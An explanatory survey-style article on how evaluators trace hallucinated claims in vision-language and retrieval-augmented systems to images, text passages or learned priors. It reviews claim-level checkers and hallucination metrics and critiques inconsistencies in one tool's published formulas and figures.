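# Hallucination attribution in multimodal systems: deciding whether a wrong claim comes from the image or the text

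## What it means to trace a wrong claim to the image or the text

Hallucination attribution means working out where a wrong or unsupported statement in an AI model's answer came from. This is harder for multimodal systems than for text-only ones because they have at least two kinds of input. A vision-language model, for example, takes images and text and produces text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts, answer questions about scanned manuals and interpret X-rays.

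Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches documents or images that look relevant and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Each image or text passage the model receives is one evidence item. The two categories overlap slightly because an image can contain printed text. An evaluator who finds a mistake in the answer then wants to know whether it came from an image, a passage, or something the model learned in training.

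Such mistakes are usually called hallucinations. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any inconsistency between what a model generates and either its input or established world knowledge. A conflict with the input is a faithfulness hallucination, as when a photo shows apples and the model writes "peaches". A conflict with world knowledge is a factuality hallucination. The survey's example is a model that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, but this could equally be described as misreading the picture, so the two categories overlap. The vocabulary isn't settled either. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a competing pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, which overlap with faithfulness and factuality but don't exactly match them.

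Measuring an answer against "the input" is also a problem when parts of the input contradict each other, because no answer can then be faithful to all of it.

### A red kettle and a passage that calls it blue

Suppose a photo shows a red kettle on a gas stove, and a retrieved passage describes the same kettle as blue, with a capacity of 1.7 litres. A user asks for a description, and the model answers that the kettle is blue, holds 2 litres, was made in Germany and stands on a gas stove. In fact, the kettle is red, holds 1.7 litres and was made in Poland.

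A single verdict on the whole answer would not help here, because the answer is right about the stove and wrong about the rest, possibly for three different reasons. Evaluators therefore split an answer into claims, the smallest parts that can each be checked as true or false. *MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025), a test platform for retrieval-augmented generation with images, splits long answers this way before checking them. Even a single sentence can need splitting. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model which wrote that the athlete on the right of a photo, in the red uniform, belonged to the American soccer team Club América. The uniform was white, so the model's description conflicts with the image. The model also got the team's country wrong, since Club América plays in Mexico City, and no one could check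 that from the photo.

A judge (a person or another model) then compares each claim with each evidence item and gives one of three verdicts. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019) defined these verdicts for images in *Visual Entailment*, borrowing them from older work on pairs of sentences. The verdict is entailment if the image holds enough evidence to conclude that the claim is true, contradiction if it holds enough to conclude that the claim is false, and neutral otherwise. The same three verdicts work for a text passage.

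| Claim in the answer | Verdict of the image | Verdict of the passage | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle is blue | Contradiction | Entailment | False (it is red) |
| The kettle holds 2 litres | Neutral | Contradiction | False (it holds 1.7 litres) |
| The kettle was made in Germany | Neutral | Neutral | False (it was made in Poland) |
| The kettle stands on a gas stove | Entailment | Neutral | True |

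Only two of the eight verdicts in the table are entailments, and one of those belongs to a false claim. The table has separate columns for support and truth, and a claim can be supported but false, or true but unsupported.

A claim is unsupported if no evidence item entails it. The claims about the capacity and the German factory are both unsupported. The claim about the colour is supported, because the passage entails it, but it is wrong. Had the answer named Poland instead of Germany, that claim would have been true but still unsupported, because no country appears in the photo or the passage. To call a claim false, an evaluator needs a reference independent of the evidence verdicts, such as a human label or a gold answer (the answer that a dataset's makers have fixed as correct). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, draws a similar distinction within factuality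 hallucination, between text that contradicts world knowledge and text that sounds factual but that nobody can verify. The survey's distinction depends on evidence in the world at large, whereas "unsupported" here refers only to the items the model was given.

### How a wrong claim arises

The same wrong claim can have different causes. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is shown a drone with eight propellers and reports four. The model may have miscounted, or the text that came with the question may have misled it. It may also have been able to count the propellers but relied instead on having learned that drones usually have four. In systems that use retrieval, the retrieved evidence may itself be wrong, or the model may combine the image and text incorrectly.

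Misreading the image is the most obvious of the five causes, and it often involves small details. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) sorts failed research reports by type of error. In those reports, a model with vision made more mistakes of detail than a text-only one, which is consistent with misreading numerals, axis labels, timestamps and table cells. Similarly, the model might call the kettle blue only because the kitchen was poorly lit.

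The passage is a likelier reason. Text-context bias, the tendency to follow text in the present input even when the image contradicts it, can be very strong. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) paired each of 499 pictures of odd scenes with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, adopted the false sentence in 92% of cases. Some of those errors may have come from the model's own expectations, since the false sentences matched them, but the text clearly did harm, because accuracy was 26% without it and 8% with it. The effect also varies a great deal. Qwen3-Instruct followed the false text in only 14% of cases, and GPT-5.1 got 68% right when a different model wrote the false sentences for 100 of the pictures. The 92% figure therefore applies to one model with one style of misleading text and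 shouldn't be read as a general rate.

Misleading text can come from the user's question or a bad description of an image, as well as from a retrieved passage. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model "What is the color of the chair?" about a picture that has a table but no chair. In the memory system of *V-Mem* (2026), the model that writes the answer receives the stored conversation and a note describing the picture, but not the picture itself. It answered "Blue Mosque" where the conversation said Hagia Sophia, because it followed the note. The error came from text if the system is taken to be only the answering model, but it began with a picture if the whole memory system is included.

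A language prior is a tendency to give an answer because of associations learned in training, regardless of what the current input shows. In Khayatan and colleagues' table example, a model asked whether there is a chair may say yes even if the question doesn't presuppose one, because tables and chairs go together in its training data. Priors matter most where the input provides no evidence. Neither the photo nor the passage indicates where the kettle was made, and a model might well have read "Germany" in descriptions of kitchen goods.

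A claim can also be wrong because the evidence is wrong. If the passage had given the capacity as 1.5 litres and the model had repeated it, the model would have read the passage correctly, and the photo could not have corrected the error. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that a wrong answer like this can carry a correct citation, because the document does contain the false statement. The blue kettle is a mixed case, because the error required both a passage that gave the wrong colour and a model that followed the passage rather than the photo, which showed the right one.

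Finally, a model can combine correct pieces of evidence into a wrong claim. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* includes reports in which the system attached evidence to the wrong thing. If the passage had covered two kettles, the model might have given the red one the other's capacity. Lai and Huang also describe a "compromise" error, in which the model blends image, text and expectation into an answer that matches none of them. Calling the kettle purple would be an example.

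*ReactBench* (2026) reviews explanations that trace hallucination further back, to the training data (objects that often appear together), the model's design (a strong language component overpowering a weaker visual one), the training objective, and the generation process, where attention to the image fades as the output gets longer. These explain why models in general are prone to hallucinate, but not which factor produced the word "Germany" in a particular answer.

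### Two questions inside "comes from"

"The claim comes from the passage" can mean either that the passage supports the claim or that it caused the model to make it. The supporting source of a claim is the image or text that entails it. The causal source is the input, or the learned tendency, without which the model would not have made the claim.

The established names for the two sides of this distinction, corroborative and contributive attribution, come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023). Corroborative attribution identifies what supports a claim, and contributive attribution identifies what caused the model to make it. According to that paper, support does not depend on the model, because the same documents would support the same sentence if a different model had produced it. Anyone with the photo, the passage and the answer can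 therefore determine what supports the claim about the stove without running the model, but they can't determine the cause that way. In the 2023 paper, contributive attribution concerned training data. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, extended the idea to the model's input, where one can remove a passage and see whether the model still makes the claim.

A source can support a claim without causing it. In the stove example, the photo shows the kettle on a gas stove, but kettles often stand on stoves, and the model might have written the same thing if given a blank picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. So on many of those questions, the image would have supported a correct answer that the model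 could produce without it. Wallat and colleagues describe a text-only version, which they call post-rationalization. A model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany answers from memory, then finds a document that agrees and cites it. The citation is accurate, but the document had no effect on the answer. Wu, Gao and Yang (2026), in *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, describe a more elaborate form in models that use search tools. The model searches repeatedly, finds nothing useful, and answers from prior knowledge, leaving a visible record of its searches.

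The opposite case would arise if the model read "1.7 litres" in the passage and rounded the capacity up to 2 litres. No evidence item entails 2 litres, and the passage contradicts it, so a search for supporting sources would find nothing. Yet the number came from the passage, and without the passage the model might not have mentioned capacity at all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this sort of misreading to explain why they look for causes, since finding the misread passage gives an evaluator something to check the claim against.

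The claim about the German factory has no supporting source either. If a language prior produced it, neither the photo nor the passage caused it, and the model would presumably still make the claim if either were removed.

If the photo and the prior would each have been enough to produce "on a gas stove", removing either one leaves the claim in place, so by the definition above neither is the cause. This is a familiar problem with defining a cause by what would have happened without it. The claim's survival when the image is removed is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that the image played no part.

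Wallat and colleagues require both properties. In their definition, a citation is faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on it. This is stricter than the survey definition of faithfulness hallucination, which requires only that the output agree with the input. Under the survey definition, the claim about the stove is faithful to the photo, however the model arrived at it. Published scores mostly measure support. For example, the vision-attributed and document-attributed hallucination rates (V-HR and D-HR) count the hallucinated claims that a judge finds an image or a passage to entail, without measuring what caused the model to write them.

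### Why the source matters for repair

Better vision, better retrieval and a weaker language prior address different causes of error, so a fix aimed at the wrong cause can be wasted. If the model correctly identified the kettle as red but followed the passage anyway, a sharper image encoder won't help. Better retrieval might fix the colour by fetching a correct passage, and the factory by fetching one that names the country. It won't fix the capacity, because the right figure was already in the retrieved text.

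On one half of the benchmark by Khayatan and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly recognised objects that were present 92.5% of the time and correctly denied unrelated absent objects 97.9% of the time. When the question presupposed an absent but plausible object, however, the model rejected the presupposition in only 59.3% of cases. Better object recognition would therefore do little to reduce these errors. The team instead trained models on pairs of answers, one grounded in the image and one hallucinated, to reduce the influence of the question's wording.

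The mix of causes differs from system to system. Ji examined 50 wrong answers and found that in 40% the model had retrieved the right image or chart but misread or ignored it, and in another 30% it had retrieved part of the evidence but failed to put it together. The sample is small, but it suggests that this system's main problems arise after retrieval. In *Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning over visual material, the largest share of errors, 40.1%, came from failing to reach or locate the evidence, while misinterpretation accounted for 27.5%. Developers of these two systems should probably invest in different improvements.

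A fix for one kind of error can also cause others. Wu and colleagues gave four models a tool for reverse image search on the web. Among runs that ended in an answer, accuracy rose by 14 to 19 percentage points for three of the models and by about 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which could usually identify the picture unaided. But in the three models that gained most, the share of answers that followed retrieved text that contradicted the image also rose, by 8 to 14 points, because the tool brought in more text that could mislead them along with more evidence. *V-Mem* reports that telling the model to treat the picture description as only a guess corrected almost none of the wrong answers and made many right ones wrong, lowering the score on those questions from 0.895 to 0.745.

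## Checking each claim against each image and each passage

Before deciding how to fix an answer, an evaluator needs to know which source, if any, supports each claim. Evaluators usually split the answer into claims, compare every claim with every piece of evidence, and combine the verdicts. MM-RAGChecker, the checking tool in Ji's MRAG-Suite, does this for answers that draw on retrieved images and text, and its rules are simple enough to follow by hand.

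### Splitting the answer

MM-RAGChecker splits an answer into claims using a few simple rules and a language model, which handles compound clauses such as numeric comparisons. Where it splits a sentence can change the result. Suppose the model had written, "The kettle on the gas stove holds 1.7 litres." The photo shows the stove and the passage gives the capacity. If the judge checks the whole sentence against each source separately, both verdicts are neutral, because the photo doesn't establish the capacity and the passage doesn't mention a stove. The sentence then counts as unsupported, even though the two sources together support all of it. If the sentence is split into two claims, the image supports one and the text supports the other.

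The size of the unit affects a detector's scores too. Chen and colleagues scored their detector, UniHD, on the same answers by single claim and by longer segment, counting a segment as hallucinated if any claim in it was. They used F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are wrong with the share of wrong items that the detector finds. With GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with vision, F1 on hallucinated items rose from 83.9 for claims to 89.0 for segments, while F1 on sound items fell from 79.4 to 74.4.

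Each claim also has to make sense on its own. A judge can't check "It holds 1.7 litres" without knowing what "it" is, especially if the passage covers two kettles. Song, Park and Kim (2026) therefore instruct the splitter in *MAVIS*, a benchmark for answers with citations, to replace words like "he" and "it" with full names.

Some claims depend on two sources even when split as finely as possible. If a user asks when the building in a photo was constructed, the photo identifies the building and a passage gives the date, but neither alone establishes that the building in the photo dates from that year. A strict judge that sees one source at a time should return neutral for both, while a lenient one will credit the passage alone. Such claims are common because people often use these systems to look up facts about something in a picture.

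### Judging each pair

MM-RAGChecker compares each claim with up to three images and three passages, so a claim gets at most six verdicts. The judge receives the image itself rather than a caption. Each verdict is entailment, neutral or contradiction, with no numeric score. Ji sets the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero to make verdicts as consistent as possible across repeated runs.

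In Ji's experiments, however, the answering model could receive up to five images and five passages. If the checker kept its default limit, it left up to four of those ten items unchecked. A claim taken from the fifth passage would then count as unsupported, even though the model had received that passage.

### Merging the verdicts

The tool then gives each claim one label. If any item entails the claim, the label is entailment. If none does but at least one contradicts it, the label is contradiction. Otherwise it is neutral. Separately, the tool sets an image flag to 1 if at least one image entails the claim, and a text flag to 1 if at least one passage does. For the four kettle claims, the results are:

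| Claim | Photo | Passage | Merged label | Image flag | Text flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle is blue | Contradiction | Entailment | Entailment | 0 | 1 |
| The kettle holds 2 litres | Neutral | Contradiction | Contradiction | 0 | 0 |
| The kettle was made in Germany | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| The kettle stands on a gas stove | Entailment | Neutral | Entailment | 1 | 0 |

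Because one entailment is enough, "blue" is labelled as supported even though the photo contradicts it. If the model had correctly written that the kettle is red, the label would still have been entailment, because the photo would have entailed the claim even though the passage contradicted it. The merged label is therefore the same for the right and wrong answers when the sources disagree about the colour.

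The flags keep part of the difference, because "blue" has only the text flag and "red" would have only the image flag. But the image flag is 0 both for "blue", which the photo contradicts, and for "Germany", which the photo neither supports nor contradicts. This ambiguity affects V-HR and D-HR, which Ji calculates from the flags and the merged labels alone. To find conflicts between sources, an evaluator has to go back to the individual verdicts, which MM-RAGChecker stores.

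Giving contradiction priority over entailment would catch "blue", but it would also reject "red", because the passage contradicts it. This is a serious drawback with retrieval, because searches often return distractors, such as a page about a similar kettle from the same maker, and one of those could overturn a correct claim. Giving entailment priority protects against this, but then a single false entailment among six verdicts makes a claim look supported. A fourth label for claims with both an entailment and a contradiction would avoid the choice. It wouldn't determine which colour is right, but the evaluator would know where to look.

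MM-RAGChecker also marks an evidence item as "used" if it entails at least one claim. Ji reports that the main test model, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, used about 2.1 of 10 retrieved items and concludes that the model underuses its evidence. That may be right, but the measure only tests whether an item supports a claim, so an item the model ignored still counts as used if it happens to agree with the answer.

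Ji's other figures also need careful reading. The paper's text says 68% of LLaVA's claims are supported, rising to about 90% when the model receives only the right evidence. But in the main results table, images entail only 44% to 66% of the model's claims on every dataset. Another table gives 29.6% for pages of scientific papers, even with only the right evidence. On a set of natural photos, the main table lists 57.8% of LLaVA's claims as neutral and 54.8% as entailed, which is impossible if each claim has one label. Ji doesn't name the judge model or report how often its verdicts match human ones. MM-RAGChecker describes its method clearly, but these problems make its published numbers weak evidence about any particular model.

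### What the text-only tools had

Ji built on two tools that check text against text. *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) breaks an answer into short statements of subject, relation and object, then assigns each statement one of the three verdicts by comparing it with a reference text. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) checks individual claims in retrieval-augmented generation and measures the search and answering steps separately. MM-RAGChecker keeps the claims, the verdicts and several of RAGChecker's measures, and adds images as evidence.

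RAGChecker compares the claims in an answer with both a gold answer and the retrieved text, so it can separate cases that the merged labels combine. A wrong claim that the retrieved text supports, like "blue", points to a bad passage or a model that relied on the wrong source. A correct claim without that support suggests that the model learned the answer in training.

MM-RAGChecker uses a gold answer mainly to find omissions. In Ji's example, a model correctly describes a marmot's appearance and habitat but leaves out that it lives at high altitude, and comparing its response with the gold answer reveals the omission. The merged labels don't depend on the gold answer, so they don't show that "blue" is false.

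Ji's "self-knowledge" measure no longer seems to make sense as defined. It is the share of entailed claims that no evidence item entails. Under the merging rule, a claim is entailed only if some item entails it, so this share should always be zero, but Ji reports values as high as 17.2% in the main table. The measure works if "entailed claims" is replaced with "claims that are correct according to the gold answer". Perhaps Ji's code does something like that, but the published formula doesn't.

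### Checkers that bring their own evidence

Other checkers don't use the retrieved passages and test only whether a text fits an image or the facts. UniHD gathers new evidence with tools. *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) and *HalluScope* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead train models to mark the exact wrong words and name the type of error. MAVIS belongs to a different group of methods, in which the answering model has to cite its own sources.

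| Design | Input | Output | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniHD (Chen and colleagues) | An image and a text | For each claim, hallucinated or not, with a reason | 620 image–text pairs with human labels |
| ZINA (Wada and colleagues) | An image, a description of it, and a caption written by a person | The wrong words, one of 6 error types, and a correction | Descriptions by 12 models, with human labels |
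| HalluScope (Jin and colleagues) | An image and a model's response | The wrong words, one of 12 error types, and an explanation | Benchmarks including MHALO and HalLoc |
| MAVIS (Song and colleagues) | A question, a photo, and retrieved images and passages | A long answer with citations | 1,000 questions with human labels |

In UniHD, a large model (GPT-4V or Google's Gemini) writes questions about each claim, and the questions determine which tools run. An object detector locates the things that a claim mentions, a text reader transcribes any writing in the picture, and a web search looks up facts. Questions about colour or position go back to the large model. For the claim that a footballer played for Club América, for example, the text reader found "DALLAS" on the player's uniform. The large model then uses the image and all this evidence to decide whether each claim is hallucinated.

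Three annotators labelled the test data, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. On texts about images, UniHD with GPT-4V reached an average claim-level F1 of 81.6, against 79.1 for GPT-4V with two worked examples and no tools. Most of the gain came from claims about facts (about 10 points) and about text in images (about 5). The gain for attributes such as colour was only 0.3 points, which makes sense because the tool for checking them is the same model that gives the final verdict. UniHD would therefore probably catch the blue kettle little better than GPT-4V alone. The experiments started from claims that were already split, so the scores don't account for mistakes in splitting.

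UniHD could catch the error about the German factory, however, because its web search might find the Polish manufacturer. MM-RAGChecker can only label that claim neutral. But UniHD has just two verdicts, so it has to give one of them even to claims that lack evidence. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the judge marked a claim about a Volkswagen logo as hallucinated because there was no "sufficient detail to confirm" it. A system with three verdicts would have labeled that claim neutral.

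A checker can also reach the wrong verdict from correct evidence. In another example, the text reader correctly read "POLICA MILITAR" on a car, while the claim gave the text as "POLICIA MILITAR". GPT-4V detected the difference but attributed it to a typo and accepted the claim.

### Marking the wrong words

A detector that marks words can be more precise than one that judges whole claims. In Wada and colleagues' example, a model describes a truck with its doors open, "revealing several books". The only mistake is "books", so the ideal output marks that word, labels it an object error and proposes "containers and boxes". The other error types are attribute, number, text in the image, relation and fact. To train and test ZINA, their detector, they had 211 annotators mark errors in 6,854 descriptions of 4,759 images, and added 20,000 artificial examples.

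ZINA's F1 against the human labels was 45.2, compared with 29.4 for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. These scores are low compared with UniHD's, but the task is harder, because the detector has to find the right words and the right type of error. The image helped GPT-4o very little, as it still scored 27.0 without it. It had the human-written caption in both cases, so most of its score came from comparing one text with another. Providing the caption is a sensible way to run a benchmark, but it makes GPT-4o's score weak evidence of how well the model checks text against images, and in ordinary use there would be no such caption.

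ZINA also scored slightly higher than UniHD on UniHD's own test of texts about images, with an average claim-level F1 of 83.1, a lead of 1.4 points. But the results table lists identical precision, recall and F1 for ZINA on hallucinated claims and on sound ones, which looks like a copying error, so the lead is weak evidence that ZINA is better.

HalluScope needs only the image and the response, not the caption, according to the model card hosted by FriendliAI, a company that serves AI models. Jin and colleagues trained two versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on nearly 30,000 examples that an automated pipeline produced from eight datasets. They report the best results so far on HalLoc, a test of classifying errors, and on MHALO, a test by Cai, Gu and colleagues of locating hallucinations down to the individual token (a word or part of a word). Training a model to find and classify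 errors together improved both skills.

HalluScope sorts its 12 error types into two groups, perception and reasoning. Perception covers objects, writing in the image, numbers, colour, shape and position, while reasoning includes faulty logic, miscalculation and wrong knowledge. The labels describe the content of a mistake, not its cause. If a model called a red kettle blue, that would be a colour error and therefore a perception error, even if the model had identified the colour correctly from the image but followed the passage. The detector never receives the passage, so it cannot distinguish this case from a misreading of the image.

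### Making the model cite its sources

Song and colleagues have the answering model cite its own evidence. The model receives a question with a photo, writes search queries, gets back documents (images or passages), and ends each sentence of its answer with citations. The questions come from Reddit posts, excluding any that at least one of four language models could answer without the photo. For the test set, human annotators checked which facts in the Reddit answers were relevant and which documents supported them. On a sample of 100 question–answer pairs, the annotators' agreement on support had a kappa of 0.80.

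GPT-4.1 then scores the citations, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Recall compares a sentence with all its cited documents together, while precision compares it with each cited document separately and takes the average. Judging the documents together solves the problem of the building identified from a photo and dated from a passage. Precision can still be low when a sentence combines sources. If a model writes "The kettle on the gas stove holds 1.7 litres" and cites both the photo and the passage, recall is 1. But each document supports only half the sentence, so precision is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5, although both citations are necessary. Splitting the claim into two sentences with one citation each would score 1 on both measures.

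To test GPT-4.1 as a judge, Song and colleagues had people rate 600 answers. The human scores correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.90 for recall and 0.80 for precision. These correlations are high given that the raters agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.59). But they combine image and text citations, so they don't show that GPT-4.1 is equally reliable on both.

This matters because the main result is a large gap between the two. When four models could retrieve only text, their F1 for citation quality, which combines recall and precision, was between 67 and 79. With only images it was between 17 and 53. Mixing the two made the image citations worse still, as these averages over the four models show:

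| | Text only or images only | Text and images together | Together, with documents described first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of text citations | 75.2% | 71.9% | – |
| Precision of image citations | 46.9% | 26.8% | 56.0% |
| Share of retrieved passages cited | 55.9% | 63.5% | – |
| Share of retrieved images cited | 44.0% | 25.5% | 39.3% |

For the last column, the model first described each document separately, without seeing the question or the user's photo, and then wrote its answer from the descriptions. GPT-4.1 still scored the citations against the original documents. Image precision more than doubled, so a judge that is strict about images can't be the only reason for the low score in the mixed setting. Song and colleagues conclude that the question and the surrounding material bias how models interpret pictures. That is plausible, but the extra step also turns every image into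 text, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the models work better from text.

In a further test, Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o five images and varied the number of passages. Adding a single passage cut the share of images it cited from 58% to 26%. With more than four passages, the share settled at around 15%, although the remaining image citations became more accurate. The added text clearly changed what GPT-4o cited, but it is harder to tell how much it changed what GPT-4o relied on. As Wallat and colleagues pointed out, a model can cite a document that had no effect on its answer, and it can presumably also use an image without citing it.

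## How visual and textual hallucination rates are calculated

An evaluator can use the verdicts on each claim to calculate hallucination rates and compare models. CHAIR, one of the earliest such rates, covers only images. Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to measure how often image captions mention objects that aren't in the picture, and researchers still use it.

### Rates for images alone

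*CausalLens*, a method for reducing hallucination, uses CHAIR as one of its tests. In this test, a model describes photos from MSCOCO, in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. A program then finds the words in each caption that refer to MSCOCO's object types, including synonyms, and compares them with the photo's labels. An object counts as hallucinated if the caption mentions it but the labels don't include it.

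CHAIR gives two rates. CHAIRi is the share of a caption's objects that are hallucinated, averaged over captions, and CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. Suppose one caption names four objects, one of which is absent from the image, and another names two that are both present. CHAIRi is then (25% + 0%) / 2 = 12.5%, and CHAIRs is 50%. Pooling the six objects before dividing would raise CHAIRi to 16.7%.

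Newer work shows the same gap between error rates per claim and per answer. *GraphLoom* (2026) presents a system that answers questions using images and a graph of retrieved facts. In its tests, an automatic checker found 25.2% of claims by an older model, LLaVA-1.5, to be unsupported, but people judged only 39.5% of the examples to be free of hallucination. These figures are compatible because if an answer has three claims, each with an independent 25.2% chance of being unsupported, only about 42% of answers will have no unsupported claim.

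CHAIR misses most kinds of error because it only checks whether the objects an answer mentions are in the image. The kettle answer names a kettle and a stove, and both are in the photo, so even with a vocabulary that covered both objects, it would score zero, the best possible result, despite getting the colour, capacity and country wrong.

CHAIR also can't identify the source of the errors it does find. If a caption mentions a chair that isn't there, the score is the same whether the model misread a shape, followed the question or relied on a language prior, because CHAIR compares only the caption with the labels. MMHal-Bench, another test that *CausalLens* uses, covers colours, counts and positions as well as objects. But its rate doesn't identify the source of errors either, because the judge decides only whether the response mentions something that isn't in the image.

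POPE comes a little closer to identifying a cause by varying its questions. It asks whether particular objects are in a photo and selects the absent ones in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the photo. A model that does worst on the last group is probably relying partly on associations between objects. LLaVA-v1.5-7B with the *CausalLens* correction had an F1 of 87.66 on common objects and 85.19 on associated ones. The difference is small, and neither score suggests a cause without the other.

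### The formulas in MM-RAGChecker

Ji's MM-RAGChecker has rates for both images and text, and calculates most of them from the merged labels and the image and text flags. The table below applies the formulas to the kettle answer, counting the photo and the passage as the two retrieved items. The example uses an assumed gold answer with four claims: the kettle is red, holds 1.7 litres, was made in Poland and stands on a gas stove.

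| Measure | Formula | Kettle answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | Neutral claims ÷ all claims | 1/4 |
| Faithfulness | Entailed claims ÷ all claims | 2/4 |
| Self-knowledge | Entailed claims that no item entails ÷ entailed claims | 0/2 |
| Claim recall | Gold claims that appear in the answer ÷ all gold claims | 1/4 |
| Context precision | Items that entail at least one claim ÷ all retrieved items | 2/2 |
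| Visual hit rate | Images that entail at least one claim ÷ all retrieved images | 1/1 |
| Text miss rate | Passages that entail no claim ÷ all retrieved passages | 0/1 |
| Cross-modal agreement | Claims with both flags ÷ claims with at least one flag | 0/2 |
| V-HR | Neutral claims with the image flag ÷ neutral claims | 0/1 |
| D-HR | Neutral claims with the text flag ÷ neutral claims | 0/1 |

Three of the four claims are false, but the hallucination rate is only 25% because "Germany" is the only neutral claim. "2 litres" is labelled a contradiction, so it counts towards neither hallucination nor faithfulness, and "blue" counts towards faithfulness.

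Correcting the colour would make some scores worse. If the model had written "red", the merged label would be the same, so the hallucination rate and faithfulness wouldn't change. But the passage would no longer entail anything in the answer, so context precision would fall from 100% to 50% and the text miss rate would rise from 0 to 100%. Claim recall is the only measure in the table that would improve, from 1/4 to 2/4, because it is the only one that uses the gold answer.

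Cross-modal agreement is also easy to misread, because a low score may only mean that the images and passages contain different information, which is often the reason for retrieving both. Ji takes a low score as a sign that a model commits to one type of evidence instead of reconciling both. But if the answer had said only that the kettle stands on a gas stove and holds 1.7 litres, the score would be zero even though both claims are true and the photo supports one and the passage the other. The score also can't reveal disagreement, because a passage that contradicts the photo affects it in the same way as a passage about something else.

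Ji also subtracts text scores from image scores to find which kind of evidence a model favours. This requires separate recall and precision values for images and text. Ji says that both measures use the flags but gives no formula for either.

### What the definitions imply

A claim counts towards V-HR only if it has an image flag and a neutral label. But the image flag means that at least one image entails the claim, and one entailment is enough to label the claim "entailment" instead of "neutral". No claim can meet both conditions, so V-HR is always zero. D-HR is always zero for the same reason, and self-knowledge is always zero for a similar one.

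One version of Ji's paper divides by the number of neutral claims, and another by the number of claims not labelled entailment. The change makes no difference, because a claim with either flag must be labelled entailment. If an answer has no claims in the denominator, both rates are undefined.

Each claim has exactly one label, so the hallucination rate, faithfulness and the share of claims labelled contradiction add up to 100%. In the kettle answer, 25% of claims are labelled contradiction.

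The formulas for image and text recall and precision are missing, so the measures could be defined in two ways. Both may be the share of the answer's claims with the relevant flag, in which case recall and precision must be equal. Or Ji may have applied the general formulas to each type of evidence separately. Image precision would then equal the visual hit rate, and text precision would be 100% minus the text miss rate. Recall would have to be the same for images and text, because its formula compares the gold answer with the model's answer and doesn't use the evidence.

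### The published figures

Ji reports a V-HR of 66.87% for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on Chart-MRAG, a set of questions about charts. On WebQA, which uses images and text from the web, V-HR is 12.41% for Phi-4 and 32.44% for Anthropic's Claude. Under the published formula, all three rates should be zero, regardless of how the results are averaged.

Other models also have image hallucination and faithfulness scores that add up to more than 100%, as LLaVA did on natural photos. In the main table, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has image scores on Chart-MRAG of 57.3% for hallucination and 54.9% for faithfulness, a total of 112.2%. The table has 24 such pairs, for three models on eight datasets, and 21 of them total more than 100%. The highest total is 124.6%, for Claude 3.5 on Visual-RAG, a set of questions about natural photos.

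Averaging the two rates differently could produce totals like these. If one answer has a single neutral claim and another has nine entailed claims, averaging the hallucination rate over the two answers gives 50%. Pooling all ten claims gives a faithfulness rate of 90%, so the two rates total 140%. But Ji's formulas calculate both rates over the same set of claims, so this would still depart from the published method.

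Qwen's recall and precision on Chart-MRAG fit neither reading. Its image recall is 8.9% and its image precision is 85.2%, so the two aren't the same fraction. Its text recall is 14.7%, so recall isn't equal for images and text.

The context precision figures also conflict with Ji's own summary. By its formula, context precision is the share of retrieved items that support something in the answer. Ji's text gives a figure of about 21% for LLaVA-v1.6-34B. In the main table, however, LLaVA's context precision for images is between 67.4% and 92.2% on seven datasets and 12.0% on the eighth, Visual-RAG. For text, it is 22.3% and 28.6% on the two datasets that have passages. An average of 21% would require Visual-RAG to have most of the weight, but it has only 298 questions after filtering, compared with 19,480 in WebQA.

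Even the simple accuracy scores differ between Ji's text and tables. Ji reports in the text that LLaVA answered 62.5% of all questions correctly, and 47.8% after a filter removed the easier ones. In the tables, LLaVA never scores above 34.6% on any dataset, with or without the filter, so neither overall figure can be an average of the table scores.

An appendix and a separate table agree on some figures but not others. The appendix gives Phi-4 a context precision on WebQA of 14.5% for images and 13.0% for text when the model receives the right evidence mixed with distractors. The difference is therefore 1.5 points and the text miss rate should be 87%, which matches the table. For Phi-4 on Chart-MRAG, however, the table gives a difference of 59.5 points, while the appendix gives precisions of 9.9% and 9.5%, a difference of 0.4 points.

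RAGChecker, the text-only tool that Ji built on, may offer a clue. Ru and colleagues divide all claims into three groups: faithful claims, which a retrieved passage entails; self-knowledge, which is correct but not entailed by any passage; and hallucinations, which are incorrect and not entailed by any passage. Each metric is one group's share of all claims, and in their results the three shares add up to 100%, within rounding, for all eight systems.

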